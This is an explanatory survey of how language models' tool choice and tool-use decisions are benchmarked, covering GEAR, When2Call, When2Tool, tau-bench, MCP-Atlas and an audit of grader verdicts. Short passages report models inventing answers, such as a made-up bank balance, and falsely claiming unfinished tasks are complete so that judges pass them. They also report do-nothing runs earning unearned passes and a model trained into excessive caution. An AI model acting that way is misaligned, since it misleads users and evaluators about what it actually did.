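Description matching was a much stronger baseline. Lu and colleagues devised this version, which Paranjape and colleagues do not describe. It used about a tenth of GEAR's computation and scored 14 points higher on both arithmetic and translation, while GEAR scored 14 points higher on open questions and 27 points higher on commonsense questions. Lu and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and translation requests contain distinctive words that are easy to match with a description. A question about which decade a magazine first published a chart has no such words, so the form of the draft answer is more helpful.

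A further test supports this explanation. With ten tools, removing P raised GEAR's score by 10.9 points on translation but lowered it by 15.4 points on open questions. For requests with obvious keywords, comparing the draft with the tool responses seems to add noise.

Neither method is clearly better overall. Averaged over the four types of request, GEAR scores 73.5% and description matching 70.3%. Averaged over the 15 sets, GEAR scores 75.4% and description matching 75.7%, because six of the sets are translation and each other type has only three. Description matching would work better for an app that mostly handles sums and translations, and GEAR for one that gets a lot of general questions.

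Another baseline, BM25, is a standard formula for ranking texts by shared words. It scored 61.4% on open questions, level with GEAR, but only 13.2% on commonsense questions, 0.6% on arithmetic and 0% on translation. Word matching probably fails on arithmetic, where matching by meaning does very well, because a sum written in digits shares almost no words with a description of a calculator. A further baseline looked up the most similar requests among 50 labeled examples per tool and copied their label. It beat GEAR on translation (94.1%) and open questions (70.9%) but did worse on arithmetic (66.8%) and commonsense questions (55.3%). GEAR's main advantage over this method is that it needs no labeled requests, though a developer who could label 200 requests in an afternoon would have had a competitive alternative.

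GEAR sometimes did better with a smaller model. GPT-2 large, with 774 million parameters, scored 73.9% on open questions and 82.9% on commonsense questions, both higher than GPT-Neo. It also averaged higher on translation, at 88.0%, but that figure leaves out Arabic, the language on which GPT-Neo did worst. On arithmetic, accuracy fell as the models got smaller, from 85.0% for GPT-Neo to 73.2% for GPT-2 large and 59.8% for GPT-2 medium. Lu and colleagues argue that small models mainly struggle to write calls that a tool can parse. That would explain the pattern, since a calculator needs a valid formula while a search engine accepts almost any text.

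### Examples from a different task

The strongest evidence for GEAR comes from varying the examples given to a competing method, ART. Lu and colleagues took a version of ART that matches texts by meaning, gave it examples from one dataset at a time, and tested it on another. This version used a different small model, MiniLM, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the description-matching column above.

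On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic problems, the comparison method chose the calculator 97.9% of the time when its examples also came from ASDiv. When they came from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it did so only 25.8% of the time, about what random choice among four tools would give. GEAR, which uses no such examples, chose the calculator 83.1% of the time.

| Source of the examples | Accuracy on ASDiv |
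|---|---|
| ASDiv | 97.9% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 98.3% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 93.8% |
| WebQS (questions) | 28.6% |
| TriviaQA (questions) | 25.8% |
| NQ-Open (questions) | 25.3% |
| None (GEAR) | 83.1% |

The drop depends little on which dataset the examples come from. Examples from either of the other arithmetic sets worked about as well as examples from ASDiv itself, but examples from any of the question sets failed. The method generalizes to new requests of a familiar type but not to new types of request.

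The failure was worse in the opposite direction. With arithmetic examples, the rival's accuracy on the three sets of open questions never exceeded 2.1%, far below random choice. It must have been sending nearly all the questions to the same wrong tools. On one of the three sets, it scored no more than 1.1% even with examples from that set, so the source of the examples was not the only problem there.

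How much this matters depends on the app. ART is designed to find relevant examples in a library that normally covers many types of task, which it can't do when given examples from a single dataset. A company that knows what its users will ask can write examples for each type of request and get close to 98% on arithmetic. It can't do this for types of request it hasn't anticipated, and for those a method that scores 83% without examples is safer than one that might score 98% or 26%.

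### Scoring a procedure or scoring a model

GEAR's tool-grounding accuracy measures a whole selection procedure, of which small models are only a part. GPT-Neo writes a draft answer and trial tool calls, MPNet compares texts, and ordinary code calculates the scores and selects the tool with the highest one. The large model receives the request only after the tool has been chosen. Replacing GPT-J with GPT-3 as the large model would therefore not change the tool-grounding accuracy, though it could greatly change the final answers.

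Later tests mostly score the model's own choice. Lee and colleagues describe one called RoTBench, in which the model sees a list of tools and must name the correct one. The test grades the arguments only when the model chose correctly, so a wrong choice does not also count as an argument error. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) likewise defines tool selection as the model's ability to identify the right tools from a set of candidates, and reports precision, recall and F1.

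The change makes sense because current models usually choose the tool themselves. It also affects how to use the results, since a high score for GEAR is a reason to use GEAR, possibly with a different large model, while a high score on RoTBench is a reason to use the model that was tested.

The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because every test uses some procedure to run the model. *AppSelectBench* (2025) asks models which application to use for a task and counts the answer as correct if it is in a set of valid applications. It runs each model with a plain prompt, with examples in the prompt, and with retrieved information, and compares the results with random choice and a simple set of rules. If a model's score rises when examples are added, part of the score is due to the examples, and running the same model in several ways makes that contribution visible.

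Selection procedures like GEAR are still used. Software can narrow down a large catalogue before the model chooses, and *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling* (2025) grades that step with measures based on how the software ranks the tools. One of them, mean reciprocal rank, gives 1 if the first correct tool is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. The paper also scores the accuracy of the selected function, which counts as correct if it is one of the acceptable tools at that point in a reference plan.

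GEAR combines both steps by ranking the tools and keeping only the top one. If the calculator ranks second for a sum, the request counts as a complete failure. This is fair for GEAR because it never passes the second tool to the large model. It would be too strict for software that passes its top five tools to a capable model for the final selection, where a ranking measure is more useful.

GEAR also cannot decline to choose a tool. It takes the highest-scoring tool even if every score is low, but this does not lower its accuracy figures because every dataset in the study has a target tool. When Lu and colleagues built GEAR into a chatbot, where many messages need no tool, they had ChatGPT first decide whether each message needed one and sent GEAR only those that did. Fifty people used the chatbot for two weeks, and the researchers report that over 90% of queries went to the right tool. That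 figure comes from a user survey, without target tools fixed in advance, so it is not comparable with the 85.0% on arithmetic. A much stronger model had also already decided which messages needed a tool.

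## The case for also scoring the decision not to call a tool

In GEAR's chatbot trial, ChatGPT decided which messages needed a tool before GEAR chose one. Most apps leave both decisions to the same model, but a test in which every request has a target tool measures only the choice of tool. A model that calls a tool for every message loses no points on such a test, even if it would search the web in reply to "thank you". To catch this, a test should include requests that need no tool and count a call on them as an error.

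Suppose a test has 80 requests that need a tool and 20 direct questions that don't. One model calls a tool every time and picks the right one for all 80 tool requests. A more selective model calls the right tool on 72 of the 80 and answers 18 of the 20 direct questions without a call. On the 80 tool requests alone, the first model leads by 100% to 90%. When the direct questions are also scored, it scores zero on those 20 and trails by 80% to 90% overall.

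Testing only abstention has the opposite flaw, because a model that never calls a tool gets a perfect score. BFCL's irrelevance items and MetaTool's no-suitable-tool task both have this flaw when used alone, which is why Goedel-Prover-V2 scored so well on irrelevance before its extra training.

### Measuring the decision to call

Three standard measures treat the decision whether to call a tool as a yes-or-no classification. Trigger precision is the share of requests that needed a tool among those where the model called one. Trigger recall is the share of tool requests on which the model made a call. The false-positive rate is the share of direct questions on which it made a call. None of these measures depends on which tool the model called, so they supplement tool-grounding accuracy but can't replace it.

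Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting While Learning*, combine the two kinds of error in one balanced score, which they call "tool usage accuracy". They first run the model without tools and sort the questions into easy (E) and hard (H) according to how well it does. They then offer it tools and record whether it calls one (T) or not (N). EN is the number of easy questions with no call, HT the number of hard questions with a call, and so on:

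balanced score = ½ × [EN / (EN + ET) + HT / (HN + HT)]

If the 20 direct questions are easy for the selective model and the 80 tool requests are hard, its score is ½ × (18/20 + 72/80) = 90%. The table adds a model that never calls a tool:

| | Always calls | Never calls | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger precision | 80/100 = 80% | undefined | 72/74 = 97% |
| Trigger recall | 80/80 = 100% | 0/80 = 0% | 72/80 = 90% |
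| False-positive rate | 20/20 = 100% | 0/20 = 0% | 2/20 = 10% |
| Balanced score | 50% | 50% | 90% |

The 80% precision of the always-calling model comes entirely from the mix of requests. With 20 tool requests and 80 direct questions, its precision would be 20%, even though it would behave the same way. Recall, the false-positive rate and the balanced score don't depend on this mix.

A balanced score near 50% can mean that a model always calls a tool, never calls one or decides at random. On six sets of mathematics and science questions, Lyu and colleagues found averages between 49% and 55% for four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B). Some of them scored near 50% because they called tools constantly. On a further set of open-ended climate questions, Claude used tools every time and GPT-4o 92.5% of the time. Reporting the two halves of the score separately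 would show when a model calls tools constantly.

### Two meanings of "needed"

All these measures require someone to decide which requests need a tool. Test designers can give each request one label that applies to every model, or check what each model can do without a tool.

Some requests need a tool whichever model is being tested, because no model can know today's weather or the contents of a company's private database from its training. For arithmetic, translation and general knowledge, the correct label can depend on the model, since a small model may need a tool for a question that a larger one answers reliably. A fixed label for "What is 18% of 2,450?" also goes out of date as models improve.

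Fixed labels do have practical advantages. Every model takes the same test, and the testers label each request only once. With model-specific labels, the testers must first run every model without tools, and two models' scores are then based on different sets of easy and hard questions. If a model can answer everything unaided, it has no hard questions, so half of its balanced score is undefined.

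### When2Call: the same label for every model

Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, chose fixed labels and avoided most of the dispute by keeping only questions that need a tool. They started from BFCL's user-contributed items and had a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, filter out those that a sufficiently knowledgeable model could answer alone, including calculations. Mixtral then helped to turn the remaining items into three kinds of question:

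- The original question, for which the correct response is a tool call.
- A version with a required detail removed, for which the correct response is to ask the user for it.
- A related question that the tool can't answer, for which the correct response is to say so.

The third kind is harder than BFCL's irrelevance items, whose tools often have little to do with the request. For example, a model with access to a database of student records has to recognize that the database doesn't contain grades.

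The finished test has 3,652 questions. For each question, it compares the probabilities that the model assigns to four responses: a tool call, a follow-up question, an admission that it can't answer, and a direct answer. The direct answer is always wrong, because the model would have to make it up. A model that always chose the tool call would score 35%. Probabilities were not available for GPT models, so a judge model sorted their free-form responses to 300 of the questions into the same four types.

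| Model | When2Call | BFCL irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| xLAM 7B (specialized in tool calling) | 42.7% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.3% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3% | 35.6% |

The models rank very differently in the two columns, partly because BFCL checks only that the model made no call. xLAM passes about 80% of those items, but Ross and colleagues found that xLAM and Qwen models rarely said they couldn't answer. They often correctly made no call, but then asked for unnecessary details or made up an answer. For a user, an invented bank balance is worse than a needless search, yet a test that records only "no call" would mark the invented balance as correct.

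Ross and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimate that 92% of the questions are of good quality. Because the labels are imperfect, differences of a few points between models mean little.

The When2Call paper also trained models to abstain, and the results show why a test has to score both calling a tool and abstaining. Adding examples from a matching training set raised a 4-billion-parameter model's When2Call accuracy from 47.8% to 67.8%, but its score on BFCL's live tool calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7% because it had become too cautious. A second method, which showed the model a good and a bad response to each question, did better. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way rose from 49.1% to 70.0% on When2Call, while its BFCL score barely changed (62.2% to 62.5%).

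### When2Tool: easy, medium and hard tasks

When2Call leaves out requests that a model might handle without a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers them with a test called When2Tool, which has 2,700 tasks in 18 simulated environments. The environments cover calculation, factual knowledge and following a procedure step by step, and each has three levels of difficulty. An easy calculation is 20 + 20, while a hard one multiplies numbers in the billions or trillions. An easy factual question asks for the capital of France, while hard ones ask about invented places and events, which no model can have seen in training.

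To check the difficulty levels, the researchers ran six Qwen3 and Llama 3 models without tools. On average, the models solved 69.4% of easy tasks, 54.4% of medium ones and 15.5% of hard ones. When tools were available and the prompt gave no advice about using them, the models called them often, even on easy tasks. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Some of those calls were useful, since models failed almost a third of the easy tasks without tools, but a capable model should not need about two calls per task to add small numbers and name capitals.

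Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. When asked to reason first about whether they needed a tool, the models made fewer needless calls but also fewer necessary ones. With this second prompt, the Llama models wrote that they would call a tool but then never produced a valid call, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

### Labels based on what each model can do

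Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, took the model-specific approach furthest. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools and counted a tool as needed if any answer was wrong. Then they offered a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model called it. They used 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

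The same arithmetic problems gave very different labels. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator on 14% of them and Llama-3.2-3B on 52%, so a fixed label would have been wrong for one of the two on many problems. The last column below is the balanced score that follows from their counts:

| Model | Problems needing the calculator | Called when not needed | Didn't call when needed | All wrong decisions | Balanced score |
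|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 45% | 24% | 41.7% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 15% | 70% | 26.5% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 14% | 74% | 38.5% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 31% | 75% | 54.0% | 46.9% |

Qwen3-4B made the fewest wrong decisions overall, but Qwen3-8B had the highest balanced score. Most of the problems were easy for Qwen3-4B, so its failure to call the tool on 70% of the hard ones barely affects its total number of wrong decisions. A developer worried about wrong sums would prefer Qwen3-8B's errors, while one paying for each call might prefer Qwen3-4B's. On the factual questions, the models made the wrong decision between 30.8% and 41.8% of the time.

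The cutoff of one failure in ten is a choice that affects the labels. The average share of arithmetic problems labeled as needing a tool was 26.2% with five runs per problem and 34.7% with fifteen, because more runs give a model more chances to fail. The definition also ignores whether the tool would help. A TruthfulQA question that a model fails still counts as needing a search even if the search would return the same misconception.

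### Do models know when they need a tool?

Both teams also trained linear probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether it would fail without a tool. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers a model computes while processing a request, and a linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers.

Sun and colleagues found that the probe worked well on all six models, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs a tool than to one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that models already encode whether they need a tool but fail to use that information.

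Cheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training a second probe to predict whether the model would make a call. At the point where the model starts its response, the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns in the hidden states, although the patterns should be similar if the need for a tool drove the decision. In the two models they traced in detail, the first probe had correctly predicted whether a tool was needed in most cases where the model decided wrongly. When a model made a needless call, its hidden states often clearly indicated that the tool was unnecessary.

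The information is usable. When Cheng and colleagues let the probe force or block calls, Qwen3-8B's wrong decisions on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. But "know" may overstate what a probe finds. Long sums are harder than short ones, so an arithmetic probe might mostly be detecting their length. The probes did work less well on factual questions, whose wording gives little sign of their difficulty. The evidence on the decision itself is stronger. Shifting the hidden states along the second probe's pattern stopped at least 94% of needless calls, which shows that this pattern affects what the model does. There was no equivalent test for the first probe, so its link to behavior remains a correlation.

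Asking a model whether it needs a tool is a poor substitute for observing whether it calls one. When Cheng and colleagues asked models this before they answered, the replies matched the models' real abilities only weakly, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every factual question. Asking also changed whether the models then called a tool, in Qwen3-8B's case on 49% of the arithmetic problems. This matters for MetaTool's 1,040 queries on whether a model needs a tool, which *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* put to GPT-4 Turbo as yes-or-no questions. The model's accuracy was 84.4% when the prompt explained why models need tools and gave five examples, but 61.3% when it didn't.

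### Mathematics, code, search and translation

Models don't always err toward calling too often. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, built a test of 1,600 requests in four domains, with fixed labels for whether each request needs a tool. Their program counts a call whenever the output contains a particular marker that opens a function call. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had these results:

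| Domain | Trigger precision | Trigger recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 63.7% | 29.2% | 16.7% |
| Code | 85.7% | 25.1% | 4.2% |
| Search | 83.4% | 20.9% | 4.2% |
| Translation | 92.3% | 99.9% | 8.4% |
| All | 84.1% | 43.8% | 8.4% |

The model missed most of the necessary calls in three domains and almost none in translation. The overall recall of 43.8% isn't representative of any of the four domains, so a developer would need the results for each one. The translation result also depends heavily on the fixed labels. Anthropic advises that translation needs no tool, and many of the calls scored as correct might count as needless by a model-specific standard.

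Wang and colleagues also found a strong internal signal and used it to adjust the hidden states once per request. Overall recall rose to 71.9% and the false-positive rate fell slightly to 7.0%. These gains may be somewhat overstated because the table reports results at the best adjustment strength for each domain.

The difference from When2Tool's overcalling probably comes more from the set-up than from the domains. Wang and colleagues require one exact format for a call, and a smaller model they tested made no calls when they removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. A model's false-positive rate therefore depends on the prompt and call format, and testers should publish both with the rate.

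### How much does a needless call cost?

The main objection to penalizing needless calls is that many of them do no harm. A calculator runs almost instantly and doesn't make mistakes. Ross and colleagues left arithmetic out of When2Call partly because it involves a trade-off between compute and accuracy that users may want to settle differently. Lyu and colleagues' results give the objection some support. Before any training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 57.6% of questions correctly when told to use tools every time and 56.2% when it could decide for itself.

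When2Tool has stronger evidence on both sides. Sun and colleagues discouraged calls in different ways, and the table shows the average results across the six models. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the change in calls per task.

| Method | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: tools are expensive, use them sparingly | −6.3 points, −0.55 calls | −11.1 points, −0.35 calls |
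| Prompt: do not use any tools | −18.1 points, −0.72 calls | −41.4 points, −0.69 calls |
| Probe suggests whether to call | −1.1 points, −0.66 calls | −0.8 points, −0.24 calls |

Discouraging all calls hurt accuracy even on easy tasks, so many calls that looked needless were preventing errors. But the probe removed almost as many calls from those tasks and lowered accuracy by only about one point, so most of the calls it removed were needless.

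Besides wasting money, needless calls add delay and give tools more chances to fail. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, tested six models with and without tools. When a tool could answer the question outright, as with the number of atoms in a molecule, every model did better with tools. When the tools returned only intermediate values, most models did worse than when they reasoned without tools. On questions about financial tables, all six did worse with tools, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 55% to 22%. Accuracy also fell when the tools always answered "no information", which suggests that the process of calling, with its special format and limited space for reasoning, caused much of the drop. The study compares having tools with not having them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a single needless call.

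The balanced score gives the two kinds of error equal weight, which will be wrong for many apps. In the 100-request example, the always-calling model makes 20 needless calls. The selective model makes 2 needless calls and misses 8 necessary ones. The two models do equal harm if a missed call is 2.25 times as bad as a needless one, because 2 + 8 × 2.25 = 20. If a missed call is worse than that, as it could easily be for a calculator in an accounting app, the always-calling model is the better choice. For a tool that sends emails or makes payments, a needless call could be the more harmful error, in which case the selective model would do less than half the harm of the always-calling one.

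## The case for scoring the result instead of the choice

A user who asks how many seconds there are in three weeks wants the right number, 1,814,400, and has little reason to care whether it came from a calculator or a search engine. Supporters of outcome scoring argue that a label treats one valid route as the only one, and that this problem grows on longer tasks because each step adds more possible routes. Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCPBench*, call exact tool matching "inadequate" for such tasks.

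Many departures from a reference route also appear to do no harm. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separated calls that change something, such as canceling a booking, from calls that only look something up, and compared how many of each a model made with the number in a successful reference run. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. For GPT-5 on retail tasks, the figures were 65% and 1%. A test that required the reference lookups would therefore penalize many harmless differences. Part of the contrast comes from the grading, though, because these tasks are scored mainly on the final state of a database, which lookups can't alter.

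### Comparing the final database with a reference

Those tasks come from τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a customer-service test from 2024 with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A second language model plays the customer. The model being tested gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or reservations. According to *Counsel* (2026), when the conversation ends, a program compares the database with a known goal state and checks whether the model gave the customer the required information, such as a price.

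Suppose a customer wants to cancel a booking and find out how much the refund will be. The model might look up the booking first or the customer first, and it might check the fare twice. None of these lookups changes the database. The model passes if the booking ends up canceled, everything else stays as it was, and the reply contains the right amount. If it also cancels a second booking, the model fails because the final database doesn't match the expected one.

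*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a simulated phone. The model has to talk the customer through the repair. Each of the 114 telecom tasks combines small faults, and each fault has three parts: a function that causes it, the tool calls that fix it, and a check on the final state, such as whether the phone has service. Only the check counts toward the score, so any sequence of calls that restores service passes. Barres and colleagues also verified that no task counts as solved before the fixes have run, so a model can't pass by doing nothing.

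Some τ²-bench tasks are not graded purely on their outcome. Designers can choose among five checks for each task, and one requires every call in the reference solution to appear in the trajectory. A model can fail that check by taking a different valid route, just as it can when its choice is scored against a tool label.

Comparing final states can miss harmful steps. If a model opens another customer's records on the way to the right result, the database looks the same as if it hadn't. Some tests also check for harmful steps or side effects. According to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), ToolSandbox checks for forbidden events and for milestones along the way, while AppWorld checks for unintended changes as well as for completion.

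### Grading with a judge model

A program can't compare the final state with a reference if nobody knows in advance what the right result is. The right answer to "summarize today's news" changes every day. LiveMCPBench has 95 everyday tasks, many with answers that change over time, and a catalogue of 527 tools on 70 servers, each offering a group of related tools. The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A judge model reads the task, a list of key points that a successful attempt has to cover, the full trajectory and the tool descriptions, then marks the attempt as a success or failure.

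*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) has the judge grade only the final answer. Its 1,000 tasks use 220 tools on 36 servers, and each task has a list of factual claims that a correct answer should contain, 4.7 on average. The judge gives each claim 1 point if the answer fulfills it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't, and an answer passes if its average is at least 0.75. An answer can therefore pass without giving the user everything they asked for. If a task has four claims, an answer that gets three right and omits the fourth scores exactly 0.75 and passes, while an answer that omits one of three claims scores 0.67 and fails.

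MCP-Atlas also includes a reference trajectory for each task, but uses it only to check that the task is solvable and to diagnose failures. Those diagnoses are a good argument for outcome scoring, because a test that scored only the choice of tool would have missed most of the failures. Of about 6,900 failures, an automatic classifier attributed only 9.0% to a wrong choice of tool. It attributed more to making no call at all (10.5%), combining the evidence badly (12.0%) and stopping too early (18.7%).

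### Recent scores

The best models leave little room for improvement on the older τ-bench domains. *𝜏³-Bench*, a post by Sierra, the company that maintains the test, reports a score of about 85% for text-based models that reason before they answer. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a database of AI tests, lists τ²-bench as saturated. Sierra has since added a harder banking domain, in which the model must search 698 documents for the relevant rules and sometimes for the tools themselves. When Sierra released it in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the tasks. The pass rate was only about 40% even with the right documents supplied.

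MCP-Atlas scores are also high. The leaderboard kept by Scale AI, which developed the test, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the three is uncertain. The LiveMCPBench scores that Mo and colleagues published are for models from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 led with 78.9%, Claude Opus 4 had 70.5% and GPT-5 had 52.6%.

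A model's score can change considerably when the test's set-up changes. Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas* listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 62.3% and Gemini 3 Pro at 54.1%. In April 2026, Scale AI replaced the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors and raised the limit on calls. In later results from Bandi and colleagues, both models score about 70%, nearly erasing the eight-point gap. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the shift came from the judge.

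### When the reference outcome is wrong

A goal state is also a label, and it can be wrong or too narrow. Cuadron and colleagues checked every task in τ-bench and found errors that capped the achievable score at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. In one airline task, the reference included a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allowed compensation only if the customer changed or canceled the booking, so a model that followed the policy would fail. In another, the reference allowed only a new booking with no checked bags, so an equally valid booking with three free bags would fail. Outcome scoring was meant to avoid penalizing valid alternatives, but a goal state this narrow still penalizes them.

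The researchers corrected the references and clarified vague instructions, such as a request to pay with "the credit card" from a customer who had two. The table shows average scores over three runs on the 50 airline tasks:

| Model | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. Some of its gain probably comes from clearer instructions, which make the task easier, rather than fairer grading. Whatever the cause, someone who used the original scores to pick a model might have picked the wrong one.

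Other groups now treat the original airline set as unreliable. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known problems, and HAL offers a cleaned version with the remaining 26. Sierra has adopted corrections from Amazon's audit and from outside contributors, including Anthropic. *MAD-OPD* (2026), which used a recent release of τ²-bench, reports more than 75 task fixes in the airline and retail domains. Scores from before and after these fixes are not comparable.

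Some tasks have the opposite problem and are too easy to pass. If the correct response is to refuse a request, the database should stay unchanged, so a model that does nothing passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a program that stopped immediately scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. GPT-5's original 45.3% was only about seven points above that airline score. A tester can reduce this problem by also checking the reply, since a program that stops immediately can't explain to the customer why a ticket is non-refundable.

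### An audit of 496 verdicts

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (July 2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues ran a model on tasks from four tests to examine how often the official verdicts agree with human experts. Three experts reviewed the requests, calls, tool responses and final answers, decided whether the model had done what the user wanted, and settled their differences by discussion. Their decisions differed from the official verdicts on 92 of 496 tasks, or 18.5%.

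| Test | How it grades | Tasks reviewed | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | syntax tree and simulated state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| τ²-bench | database and text checks | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | judge model, claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | judge model, trajectory | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

The only BFCL failures that the audit breaks down come from 50 multi-turn tasks, where the program also compares the state of a simulated environment. The model officially failed 25 of them, 20 because the state didn't match and five because it gave an empty response. In some of the 20, the model had left out a necessary action. In others, the state differed from the reference only in punctuation or in a detail irrelevant to the request, so the error was in the outcome scoring. The audit gives no separate rate for the single-turn items in which the program checks only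 the call, so the BFCL row doesn't show that matching calls against a syntax tree goes wrong a fifth of the time.

On τ²-bench, the experts passed eight trajectories that the program had failed and failed three that it had passed. These errors partly cancelled out, so the official score was only five tasks, or about 4.5 points, below the experts'. They matter more to a developer who uses the individual verdicts to find a model's weaknesses.

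One of the eight wrongly failed trajectories concerned a customer who wanted to cancel two reservations and asked what their other upcoming flights cost. Two flights remained, at $402 and $306, and the model correctly answered $708. It had made all five expected calls, and the final database matched the reference. But the program failed it because the reply didn't contain the text "1628", a total that wrongly included the flights the customer was canceling. The model would have passed if it had given the customer that total.

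In one of the three wrongly passed trajectories, a customer asked to return two orders. The model transferred the customer to a human without returning anything, and passed because the reference database was also unchanged. Vaghasiya and colleagues treat this as an unearned pass for inaction, but they don't explain why the reference included no return. If the store's policy didn't allow the return, transferring the customer may have been right.

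### Why LiveMCPBench scores vary between runs

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran the same model on all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The standard deviation is the better measure of spread, because the gap between the best and worst runs tends to grow as testers add runs. With that much variation, two single-run scores for the same model would typically differ by several points, and fairly often by ten or more. Averaging five runs would cut the standard deviation to about 2.4 points.

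Scores can vary between runs for three reasons. The model being tested may take a different route or give a different answer. The scoring software, OpenBench, has a language model write a new list of key points for each task, so the standard for success can change. The judge may also reach a different verdict on a borderline case. The audit repeated the whole process every time, so its figures can't separate these causes, and the 18.9-point range doesn't measure the judge's inconsistency alone.

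If each of the 95 tasks independently had a 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation of the success rate across runs would be 4.7 points. Real tasks should give a smaller figure, because a model passes some nearly every time and fails others nearly every time. The observed 5.4 points is higher, which suggests that something, such as a server outage, may have affected many tasks in the same run. With only 23 runs, though, the excess could also be chance.

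Other studies kept the trajectories fixed and changed the judge. Mo and colleagues regraded their original LiveMCPBench trajectories with Qwen2.5-72B in place of DeepSeek-V3. All 12 models' scores fell by 1 to 13 points, although their order barely changed. GPT-4.1's score dropped from 38.9% to 27.4%. On MCP-Atlas, three stronger judges graded the same answers, and each model's highest and lowest scores were 2.1 to 4.6 points apart. That was enough to put Claude Opus 4.7 second, third or fifth depending on the judge. Checking specific claims may leave a judge less room for interpretation than grading a whole trajectory, but the two tests also used different judges and tasks.

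These comparisons show the effect of choosing a different judge, but not how much one judge's grades vary when it grades the same trajectory again. To measure that, testers would save a set of trajectories and grade each one repeatedly, first with fixed key points and then with newly written ones. Any variation with fixed key points would come from the judge, and any increase with new ones would come from changes in the key points. Running the model again would then show how much variation the model adds.

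### How far to trust the audit

The audit used one model per test, Kimi K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the other three. An evaluator's error rate depends on the outputs it grades. A model whose output often describes unfinished tasks as complete will expose weaknesses in a judge that a model with more accurate output would not. The 9.8% and 30.5% in the table could therefore reflect differences between the two models as well as between the tests.

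The paper is also unclear about how the researchers chose the tasks. They reviewed all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks, but only 89 of the 1,000 in MCP-Atlas and 200 of the roughly 5,100 in BFCL. At one point they say the experts examined "flagged" cases. If the researchers favored tasks with suspicious verdicts, the error rates for MCP-Atlas and BFCL are too high. The paper also labels the τ²-bench set as retail, but the $708 case is about flights.

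The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task. If all three experts read every trajectory, each reading took less than four minutes on average, which is short for a long series of calls. The paper gives no figure for how often the experts disagreed with one another. The paper says the individual cases will be released, which would let others check the 92 disagreements.

The researchers also have an interest in the result. Vaghasiya and Bhat work at CoreThink AI, and their paper introduces a rival test, Tool-Veritas. An earlier paper, *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), criticized τ²-bench and presented CoreThink's own reasoning system and dataset. Independent support is therefore important, and there is some for two of the tests. The errors in τ-bench's references are well documented. On LiveMCPBench, Mo and colleagues found that their default judge agreed with humans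 on about 79% of trajectories by Claude models, and GPT-4.1 mini on about 75%. The audit used GPT-4.1 mini and found a similar rate, 69%, for a different model. In 45% of the errors that Mo and colleagues analyzed, the model had wrongly claimed to have finished or to have information it lacked, and the judge had accepted the claim.

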